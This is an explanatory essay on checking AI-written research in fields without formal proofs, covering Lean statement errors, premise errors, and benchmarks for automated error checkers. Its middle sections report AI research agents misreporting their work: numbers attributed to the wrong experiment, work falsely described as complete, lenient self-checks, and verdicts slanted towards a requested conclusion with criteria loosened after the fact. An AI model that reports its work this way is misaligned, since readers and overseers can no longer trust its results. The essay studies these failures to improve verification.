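# Checking AI-Generated Research in Fields Without Formal Proofs

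## What can be checked in research that has no formal proof

AI research agents are language models with tools, such as a literature search and a programming environment, that carry out several stages of a research project without step-by-step instruction. Some carry out the whole project, from picking a hypothesis to running the analysis and writing the paper. How hard it is to decide whether to believe the paper depends on the field. Mathematicians can write an argument as a machine-checkable proof, in a formal language that lets a small program accept or reject each step. Economics, social science, law and business strategy have no such program. Their conclusions rest on assumptions about how people behave, on measures that stand in for the thing of interest, and on a choice of what to find out. A premise error is a false or unsuitable assumption, measure or objective on which the later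 steps of a project rest. It can make the conclusion wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

Most earlier automated science had a built-in check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey organised around verification, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace the field back to the Robot Scientist of the 2000s, which ran yeast-genetics experiments and logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form. Programs that tuned machine-learning models searched a narrow space, and a computer could score the results. Language-model agents take on much more open-ended questions, many of which have no comparable check.

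### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write formal statements of theorems and their proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in use. Its result does not depend on the author's standing, fluency or motives. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry", but a single command exposes the gap by listing every axiom on which the theorem depends.

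*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks, all of which assume that the formal statement is the intended one. The strictest uses a tool called Comparator, which builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. This protects against deliberate cheating, and the manual lists unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the cases that call for such suspicion. But if the trusted file states the wrong theorem, Comparator will still certify a valid proof of it.

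The mistake can be very small. A textbook theorem holds that every continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, for instance) attains its maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible translations into Lean, only one of which is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third claims only that for any point y there is a point x at which the function is at least as large, which is always true because x can equal y. A prover will fail on the version that allows an empty set, which at least gives a warning, but it will prove the trivial version at once. The standing instructions to the model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe compiling as "necessary but not sufficient" and list a wrong or empty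 statement as the leading failure.

Specialists make such errors too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports 291 corrected mistranslations. Of these, 252 were errors in the translation itself, such as a dropped hypothesis or a formula that breaks because Lean counts zero as a natural number. In the other 39, the original text left something unsaid or was wrong. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that did not match their source, although only 3 weakened the intended claim. The maintainers therefore require a person to inspect the statement whenever they receive a proof of an open conjecture.

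Mathematicians now ask first whether the formal statement of a problem is correct. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) told a forum of Lean users that an AI system had proved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős on its own. Kevin Buzzard, also a mathematician, replied that somebody first had to confirm the formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* records that the statement had indeed contained an extra hypothesis that nobody intended, though the proof turned out not to need it.

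The largest count of right answers to wrong questions comes from a study of proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a mathematics agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. A proof checker given the same reading of the problems would also have passed the other 50. For problem 75, the website that lists the problems had accurately copied flawed wording from a paper by Erdős, so the agent solved a non-trivial problem that nobody had meant to pose.

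The same wording can have several legitimate readings. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe problem 741, part of which depends on what "density" means. An agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the case of lower density remains open.

Formal proof still requires human judgement, but only to check that the theorem statement is the intended one. For their benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program to translate the problems that weren't yet in Lean. Bloom then compared each translation with the original, and could leave the proofs to the machine. In an empirical study, the equivalent of the theorem statement is spread across the research question, the definitions of variables, and assumptions that the paper may mention once or never.

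### What stands in for it elsewhere

Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing one implies that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. They put formal verification first, followed by tests that run code against known answers, physical instruments and simulators, citation of a source, scores from learned models and other proxies, the judgement of human experts, agreement among several AI agents, and finally a model's opinion of its own output.

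Expert judgement ranks sixth of eight because a system's output can mislead an expert. That is fair by the ranking's criteria, which concern how hard it is to fool a check about the claim it tests. But a check that is nearly impossible to fool may still test a claim of minor interest. Rerunning a regression settles whether the code produces the number in the table, but expert judgement, ranked four places lower, may be the best available check on the separate claim that the number measures the effect of a policy.

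The survey warns against judging a whole system by its strongest check. A program that searches for physical laws can show that its equation predicts measurements that were not used to find it, which is strong evidence of fit. But many equations may fit the same sample, so the fit does not show that this one is the true law. Ding and colleagues think researchers repeatedly make this mistake, treating evidence for a well-checked claim as support for a related claim that has not been checked.

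Their figures on disclosure also support this. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83 per cent released code, but only 38 per cent released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) that an outsider would need to repeat a run. Checks were strongest for coding and execution, and weakest for deciding what to study and whether a result is real. The survey mostly covers AI and machine-learning research, and the team did not test whether the released code runs. A second coder relabelled ten systems from abstracts alone and agreed with the original labels in 90 per cent of cases on released material, but in only 50 to 60 per cent on more interpretive matters such as autonomy, so the release figures are more reliable. Economics and social science can hardly be easier to check, since more of the argument there lies outside the code.

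### A training scheme that appears to work

In an invented example, a government asks an AI research agent whether a training scheme raises earnings. People tend to enter the scheme after a bad year. The agent has average annual earnings for participants and for a comparison group that never enrolled.

| | Two years before entry | Year before entry | Year after the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 20,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
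| Comparison group | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The agent takes the change in the trainees' earnings from the year before entry and subtracts the change in the comparison group's earnings over the same period:

(20,000 − 16,000) − (20,000 − 20,000) = 4,000

The paper reports that the scheme raises earnings by 4,000 a year. Its identification strategy, the reasoning for treating a pattern in data as causal rather than as a coincidence or a selection effect, depends on the assumption that without the scheme the trainees' earnings would have stayed flat, as the comparison group's did. In this example the assumption is false. The trainees' earnings had fallen before they entered the scheme because of a passing misfortune, such as a short illness or a lost contract. Economists call this fall Ashenfelter's dip. Their earnings would have returned to 20,000 anyway, so the scheme had no effect. Yet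 the data are accurate, the code runs, the subtraction is right and the table matches the output.

The same calculation gives zero if the earlier year is the baseline, but the extra column does not settle whether the scheme raised earnings. If the trainees had lost jobs in a declining industry and would have stayed at 16,000 for years without the scheme, the table would contain the same six numbers, even though the scheme had raised earnings by 4,000. The answer depends on what the trainees would have earned without the scheme, which no table contains because it never happened. Somebody has to find out why earnings fell, using the scheme's admission rules, interviews, or the later earnings of people who applied too late to get a place. Better still, the government could allocate places by lottery.

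In a second version of the example, the estimate is right. A lottery divides 200 applicants into 100 trainees and 100 others. At the start, 80 people in each group have jobs that pay 20,000 and 20 are out of work and earn nothing, so each group averages 16,000. Afterwards the 80 working trainees earn 25,000 each, which raises the trainees' average to 20,000, and nothing changes in the other group. The scheme raised average earnings by 4,000, and a reader will find no fault in the identification, the data or the arithmetic. But the minister had paid for the scheme to get people into work, and 20 trainees are still out of work, as many as before. The agent measured earnings instead, perhaps because the file contained earnings data but didn't mention the minister's purpose.

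### The layers of a project

The two versions go wrong in different places. Dividing a project into five layers helps separate, for each layer, what a program can test, what a reader can confirm from a document, and what remains a matter of judgement.

| Layer | In the training study | Code | Documents | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and question | Earnings, or people in work? | Almost nothing | The minister's brief, if it names the outcome | Whether the outcome serves the purpose |
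| Concepts and data | Does recorded pay capture earnings? | Duplicates, impossible values, bad merges | The codebook: what the variable includes | Whether the measure fits the concept |
| Identification strategy | What would trainees have earned without the scheme? | Earnings in earlier years, differences between the groups | Admission rules | Whether the assumption is credible |
| Estimation | Is the difference 4,000? | Nearly everything | Whether the method matches the one described | The choice among defensible methods |
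| Interpretation | Would a larger scheme work as well? | Whether figures in the text match the tables | Whether cited studies contain what the paper attributes to them | How far the finding carries |

Code is most useful at the estimation layer and nearly useless at the top layer, where a mistake does the most damage because it affects every layer below. For identification, a program can supply evidence, such as the dip, but someone has to recognise what it means.

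Readers can check more claims against documents than they can with code, though fewer than a page of citations suggests. In a medical example from Ding and colleagues, an AI system can support its reading of a chest X-ray by pointing to a real opacity in the image and still arrive at the wrong diagnosis. A reader can confirm that the opacity is there, but that doesn't establish that it supports the diagnosis. A document may also be wrong, as Erdős's paper was about problem 75.

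Legal and strategic analysis often relies on an argument from sources to a conclusion rather than on estimation. A reader can catch fabrication by looking up whether a cited ruling exists and contains the quoted words. But only judgement can settle how much weight the ruling deserves, and competent judges may disagree about the answer to the legal question itself. Strategy papers are also hard to check because their central claims often concern the future, which no document can yet confirm.

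### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers have three established ways to test a finished empirical study. Reproduction means obtaining the reported results again from the same data. Checking robustness means seeing how far the conclusion holds under other defensible specifications. A specification is one full set of choices about the sample, variables, controls and statistical model. Replication means testing the claim again on new data. Success in one gives little assurance about the others, as some further invented cases illustrate.

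The training study with the dip is reproducible, because anyone who runs the code gets 4,000. It is not robust, because changing the baseline year brings the estimate to zero. It still replicates, because next year's trainees also enter after a bad year and then recover, so a new team using the same method on new data finds 4,000 again. New data correct a chance result but repeat a bias that comes from how people enter the scheme.

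A study can be reproducible and robust but still fail replication. For example, a study might compare 40 trainees in one town, close to a factory that opened that year, with a group from further away. Its code reproduces the result, and every reasonable choice of sample and controls shows a gain, but the gain is absent in five other towns.

A paper can also fail reproduction even though its claim holds up. Suppose an author reports a gain of 4,300, and a rerun gives 3,900 because the spreadsheet behind the final table left out some rows. A lottery in another region then shows a gain of about 4,000, so the scheme works even though the reported figure was wrong.

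The study that measured earnings when the minister wanted jobs could pass all three tests. None of them touches the objective.

### Recall and precision

An automated checker is an AI system that reads a study, and often its code and data, and reports errors. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of the errors present that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. If a paper contains 10 errors and the checker reports 8 problems, 6 of them real, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. Both measures are needed because either is easy to raise alone. A checker that flags every sentence has perfect recall, but the reader must sort through many false reports. Reporting only the most obvious error in this paper would give perfect precision but miss the other nine.

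Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a person can go through the checker's reports one at a time. Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors the paper contains, including those nobody has noticed, and nobody knows that number for a real paper. One way around this is to insert errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and count how many the checker finds. The resulting figure applies only to the kinds of errors inserted. Anyone can change a sign in a table, but seeding a false assumption requires rewriting the paper so that the assumption looks natural in it.

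Recall also counts every error equally. If the training study also had nine harmless slips in its code and tables, a checker that found all nine but missed the false assumption about the dip would have a recall of 90 per cent. A government that relied on that checker would still fund a scheme that does nothing. Evaluators should therefore report recall for each layer of such work, with premise errors counted separately.

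## How an AI-run project can be consistent and still wrong

A wrong premise rarely causes a contradiction later in a project, because the AI assumes it in every later step. AI research agents make other mistakes that are just as hard to detect from the paper alone. They attribute a real number to the wrong experiment, draw a conclusion that the estimates don't support, or settle on a finding too early and then defend it. Researchers documented all of these in 2026.

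### An election that never took place

Koyama's *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (2026) describes a paper submitted to the journal *Explorations in Economic History* on whether textile industry growth had raised the vote for the radical left in the Ottoman constitutional elections of 1918. The question was reasonable and the paper had an identification strategy, so Koyama was about to send it to specialists in Ottoman history for review. Then he began to wonder whether the Ottoman Empire had held an election in 1918. It had not, and it had no constitutional assembly either.

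Koyama next gave the submission to Claude, Anthropic's language model, to check whether the author had merely got the date wrong. Claude pointed out that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd, distance to Moscow and the share of Slavic speakers. Those controls make sense for Russia, which did elect a constituent assembly in late 1917. With Claude's help, Koyama found the source, a 2025 paper by Castañeda Dower and Markevich on industrialisation and the radical left in revolutionary Russia. The submitting author had reworded the text, which might have got it past a simple plagiarism test, but had copied the whole empirical analysis. The parties named in the submission had never existed, and no Ottoman election had ever used proportional representation. A map in the submission included latitudes of 62.5 degrees, far north of modern Turkey.

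Many of the usual checks would probably have missed the error. Koyama considers the original study rigorous, so anyone with the Russian data could presumably have reproduced the tables, and the results might well have held under other reasonable specifications. The numbers described Russia correctly. The error was the claim that they described the Ottoman Empire, and no step of the calculation depended on that claim. A reader could have caught it from the variable names, but only by asking why a study of the Ottoman Empire would need the distance to Petrograd.

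A person noticed the problem first, using general historical knowledge. Claude was quick and useful after that, but Koyama had already raised the doubt about the election, so we cannot tell from this case whether Claude would have raised it unprompted. We also cannot treat the case as an example of an AI research agent at work. Koyama sees all the signs of AI in the prose, but the paper is a forgery, and nobody has established how much of it a model produced. An agent could still make the same kind of mistake without any intent to deceive, for instance by merging two files whose country codes do not match.

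### Verdicts that do not follow from the estimates

A project can also have the right setting and sound data but go wrong when it turns estimates into a conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separate the design of an analysis from its verdict. The design is the set of choices that produce the estimates, chiefly the specifications. The verdict is the answer to the research question, and it should come from a rule that maps estimates to answers. For example, the rule might be that a hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant, meaning that they would rarely occur if the true effect were zero.

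Using varied specifications in the design is useful because it tests whether a result is robust. But if the specifications give different estimates and the analyst picks the rule for reaching a verdict after seeing them, the analyst can choose which conclusion to report.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Breznau and colleagues had earlier given 73 research teams identical data, from an international attitude survey and national statistics, to test the hypothesis that it does. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of the 72 teams with a recorded verdict concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions, so two teams with similar results could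 reach different conclusions.

The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each carried out the task 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. Under a neutral prompt, they behaved much like the human teams. Most of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they reported support for the hypothesis in only a few runs. Claude Code tried about 53 specifications per run, Codex about 18, and a sample of 20 human teams about 16 per team.

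The researchers then changed the prompt in two ways. In one version, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs declaring support, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
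| Runs declaring support, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Runs declaring support, instruction to seek it | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Significant negative estimates, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Significant negative estimates, instruction to seek support | 26.0% | 24.7% |

The instruction moved Claude Code from 10 to 90 per cent support. Its estimates barely changed. The share that was significantly negative rose by seven percentage points, well within the statistical uncertainty. Anyone who audited only the regressions would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

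Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to what Claude Code left out of its plans. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans stated a rule for reaching a verdict, and 10 conclusions quoted one. Under the instruction, 8 of 20 plans stated a rule and 2 conclusions quoted one. Of the 12 instructed runs whose plans had no rule, at least 10 declared support.

Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the 18 runs that declared support, at most 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also declared support. The team found three runs that had loosened their criterion. In one of them, the agent decided after the fact that 16 of 18 effects pointing the expected way was good enough. Codex doesn't fit that explanation well either, since none of its plans under the neutral prompt contained a rule, yet its verdicts hardly changed when the instruction was added.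 A missing rule leaves an agent free to choose its conclusion, but whether it does so seems to depend on the agent and on what the user has asked for.

The user had asked Claude Code to select favourable results, so the experiment does not show that agents slant their verdicts unprompted, and the neutral runs suggest that these two did not. The risk is to a reader who sees the paper but not the prompt. The result also comes from only one dataset and two models that already have successors.

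A side experiment shows how consistent analyses can differ because of a choice that nobody wrote down. The agents tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the 2014 study behind the immigration question. Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69 per cent and Codex matched 78 per cent, but they almost never matched the exact figures. With the original code, they matched everything except one typographical error in the published table. The description omitted, among other things, how to treat the value 999,996 in a household income variable, which was a code for "no answer". An analyst who missed this would count a refusal to answer as an enormous income, and every later calculation would still run without an error message.

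### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

The best evidence on whether models make up the unsupported numbers in AI-written papers, as readers tend to assume, comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific follow-up studies. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed research directions that built on their own papers and that nobody had yet published, and set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and produced 135 papers with code and logs.

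None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. A submission could fail in several ways. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper falsely described work as complete. Only two submissions had values typed into the code and presented as computed results, which would be plain cheating.

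No submission passed, partly because the standard was strict. One failed item was enough to fail a submission, and 128 submissions lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan. Still, 83 missed scientific targets that the scientist had set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed it on none. Astra also did the grading, which is a concern.

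Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the same submissions to find where the unsupported numbers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results and the rest were settings or extraction errors. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the team put the misattributed share at 81 per cent.

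Some papers mixed up the numbers in their files. One gave 0.045 as the proposed method's error, but the files recorded that value as the standard deviation of a different run. Another credited the new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. A third reported that the method multiplied one measure of the computation required by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds one step took. Each figure is plausible in context, and the rest of the paper may not contradict it.

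The obvious automated test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, is almost worthless for this kind of error. It accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers because the values did appear somewhere in the files. A useful test has to establish that the number came from the result the sentence describes.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that attempts this in three steps. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each entry. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* is the number of distinct words in the paper's context and *b* is the number in the two contexts combined. Finally, it repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values. It certifies a number only if the score reaches 0.12 and the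 true value outscores every altered one.

For example, a reported entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled as an entropy, with a score of 0.38, and the program certified it. The program did not certify a reported result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

People judged 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified to be correctly sourced, a precision of 92 per cent. But the program certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it left uncertified were also correctly sourced, so failure to certify a number is no evidence that the number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the well-sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program certified 7 of them.

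These figures are based on only 53 errors and on human labels that were not perfectly stable. When the main annotator relabelled 20 items without seeing the first labels, 5 changed. The overall failure rate is even less certain. The team had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions for integrity, and it passed 12, while the official grader had passed 6. Both graders ranked the agents' developers in the same order, which suggests that the comparison between developers is more reliable than the count of 114 failures.

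Agents often check their own work against the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical function at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that all the experiments had finished. Because the program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, it could not detect that four planned experiments had never been scheduled. It reported 41 out of 41 complete, and the agent went on trusting that report in later reviews.

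### Early commitment and repairs that leave the premise alone

Agents can also report everything honestly and still fail because they decide too soon what the paper will say. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two machine-learning papers that their authors had submitted to a conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

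The first question was how far a developer can control the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The second question was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model for tables was designed to handle. The agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule. Earlier trials had led the researchers to expect haste, so they had set a minimum of 48 hours before writing could begin. However, they allowed a second AI agent to waive the minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient.

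In both runs the agents rejected promising ideas based on small tests, often with synthetic or hand-picked data. The rest of each project depended on the assumption that such tests could rule an idea out. In the second run the agent argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and a fallacy of proof by example. The agent did run the experiments behind the claim and reported them accurately, but they could not support a conclusion about every possible detector.

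Throughout the project, each agent could call on a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and on three outside AI reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found several of the problems that the human authors later considered decisive. On the detector paper, it objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not show that no advantage existed, which is essentially Nguyen's complaint.

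The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This made each draft more accurate but didn't change the choice of data and methods, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. This was partly because the reviews listed fatal problems next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also relied on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its assessment in their final reports. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

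The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found it so heavily hedged that he often could not tell what the agent had done. The repairs presumably contributed to this.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Both papers would therefore have passed a check for fabricated data. The graders also praised the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

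Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had answered the same questions in their own way. The task also required the agents to write a paper, with no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Since both papers were bad, the steady rejections do not show that the AI reviewers could have recognised a good one. The researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found real data to work with and used its whole budget in just over two days.

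The national-laboratory problems give some support from other fields. Lee and colleagues found insufficient backtracking in 34 of the 64 runs they inspected. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the required efficiency target and had done worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around those outcomes and checked that the experimental records were complete. The agent had no time limit and could have kept looking for the working method the scientist had asked for, although reporting a failure is honest and sometimes the right thing to publish.

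### Invented references are easier to check

The best-known AI error in scholarship is citing a work that does not exist. Unlike all the failures above, it can be checked for by anyone who looks up the title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large bibliographic databases for each title, used a language model to clean up the ones that did not match, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some references have always failed such searches because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers took the failure rate before the spread of language models as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. Their figures are estimates for whole collections and do not identify any particular reference as invented.

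By August 2025 the excess had reached 1.91 per cent of references on SSRN, an online archive of working papers in social science, law and the humanities. The rate was far lower in the other three collections, at 0.39 per cent for arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.27 per cent for the biomedical journals in PubMed Central and 0.21 per cent for the biology archive bioRxiv. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) also gives 1.91 per cent for SSRN in its summary of the audit, but the Korean outlet Money Today reported 1.19 per cent, apparently with two digits swapped. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

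The same summary covers a separate audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, which counted individual fabrications. About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 in early 2026. In computing, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 to 17 at a single computing-education conference between 2025 and 2026.

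An easy check helps only if someone does it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85 per cent of those references were still there. Journals could largely fix this by looking up the references in every submission.

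Looking up the references would not have stopped the Ottoman paper, because nearly all of them were real, recent publications. They were on unrelated topics, though, and Koyama could find only two that were relevant. Zhao and colleagues think that real works cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented ones, and reliable methods for detecting them do not yet exist. Someone has to read the cited work and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

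### What human researchers do too

Most of these failures are older than language models. The 73 human teams' conclusions often didn't match their estimates, even without any instruction to an AI, and a researcher who wants a certain result can try many specifications until one produces it. People also misreport numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used a program called statcheck to recompute about 250,000 significance values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. This is a different error from attaching a real number to the wrong experiment. Nobody knows how often people make that second error, because human researchers seldom publish every file their work produced.

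Human researchers also cling to weak ideas. Kirgis and colleagues believe a person in the agent's position might have abandoned the failing approach much earlier. They may be right, but they compared the agent with authors who had worked on the questions for months, and no person attempted the same task under the same limits.

The agents did better than people on one kind of bias. A reanalysis of the 73-team data by Borjas and Breznau linked researchers' views on immigration to the specifications they chose and the effects they reported. Alizadeh and colleagues found an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations among the teams most opposed to immigration and −0.001 among neutral teams, a small difference in the expected direction. Telling the agents to hold such a view changed many of their choices but not their average estimates.

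Some features do seem peculiar to AI. Careful scholars almost never cite a title that does not exist. It is also hard to imagine one sentence of instruction raising the number of supportive verdicts among 20 independent human teams from 2 to 18. A user can also easily rerun an agent and keep the version with the preferred conclusion.

To the extent that AI agents share an assumption, agreement among their runs is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent teams. The agents in the immigration study varied their specifications, Claude Code about as much as the human teams, but on some questions they made similar choices. A quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10 per cent of Claude Code's runs and 5 per cent of Codex's. Although the two agents come from competing companies, their specifications resembled each other more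 than either agent's resembled the human teams'. If the effect of immigration differs in Eastern Europe, 40 runs could agree closely and all miss the difference.

A reader who doubts a study by a human researcher can ask the researcher why the sample excludes certain countries or which run produced a figure. A reader of an AI agent's study often has only the paper, without the code, logs or prompt. Without the prompt, nobody could tell whether any one of Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts came from a request to test the hypothesis or a request to support it.

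## The case for automated checkers that are themselves tested

AI agents can write empirical papers faster than people can read them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) argues that other AI systems will therefore have to do the checking, and that somebody must measure how many errors those systems find before anyone relies on them.

The two economists, at the University of Zurich, encountered the problem in their own project, Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), which generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. Each paper studies the effect of a policy such as a tax, a subsidy or a law. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 proposes the question, fetches real data from public sources, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts and revises the paper. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review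 the drafts, audit the code and compare each paper with published research, and no model evaluates its own work. A November 2026 article in *The Economist*, republished by the Hindustan Times, mentions the findings that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially lowered investment in construction and that Egypt's 2016 currency depreciation affected makers of consumer goods more than makers of capital goods.

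Despite all this reviewing by models, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did not know how good the papers were, because skilled human reviewers were too expensive. A referee who spent one working day on each paper would need about four years to review them all.

They see a large benefit if the papers can be trusted, because most policies in most countries have never been carefully evaluated. If the papers are full of errors, producing them in bulk is a bad idea. If an AI system does the checking, someone still has to establish whether that system is reliable, which economists know as the problem of who monitors the monitor. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott propose testing the checker on known errors.

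Ideally, they argue, everything that can be verified should be. Their example is a paper that reports downloading data from the US Census Bureau, running a two-way fixed effects regression (which accounts for lasting differences between places and for shocks common to all of them) and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, and a reliable checker should report any that is false. Whether the regression isolates the effect of the policy is a separate question that is much harder to settle from the files.

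### How to test a checker

A test needs a list of what counts as an error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott drew up the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which they believe is the first such scheme for policy evaluation. They do not claim that the current version, 0.92, covers every verifiable error, and they expect to revise it repeatedly, as doctors have revised the International Classification of Diseases.

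The CRED benchmark then measures how many errors of the listed kinds a checker detects. It covers 80 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the software around it. The main recall figures come from a pool of papers with one known error each. A second panel tests 18 of the configurations on papers with two errors. A third repeats the test for 10 configurations, since a language model can give different answers about the same paper on different days. To measure precision, an expert, Bente Presse, judged whether the errors that a checker reported were real.

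*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of machine-learning papers, shows what both measurements involve. The team built a checker in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 looks for mistakes and a second copy re-examines each one and discards false alarms. To measure recall, they took five papers that members of the team had written, made three copies of each and inserted six mistakes into every copy. Some of the 90 errors were simple miscalculations or wrong citations, while others required advanced mathematics to notice. The checker read each copy three times and found 60 per cent of the errors on average. It did best on formulas, at 67 per cent, and worst on cross-references, at 54 per cent.

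To measure precision, the team reviewed all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in a sample of 60 published papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83 per cent. The judges belonged to the team that built the checker, which may have made them generous. The sample also included only papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, so precision might differ in cleaner papers.

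The checker was less reliable about which mistakes mattered. People considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation, but the checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as substantive. The team had also told it to ignore experimental design, which they classed as subjective. The 60 per cent recall therefore does not measure whether the checker would detect an experiment that could not answer its research question.

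Scoring needs a strict rule for what counts as finding an error. The comment "the identification may be weak" applies to many economics papers, and a benchmark that gave credit for it would reward vagueness. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark that tests whether a model can both identify an error and locate it in the paper.

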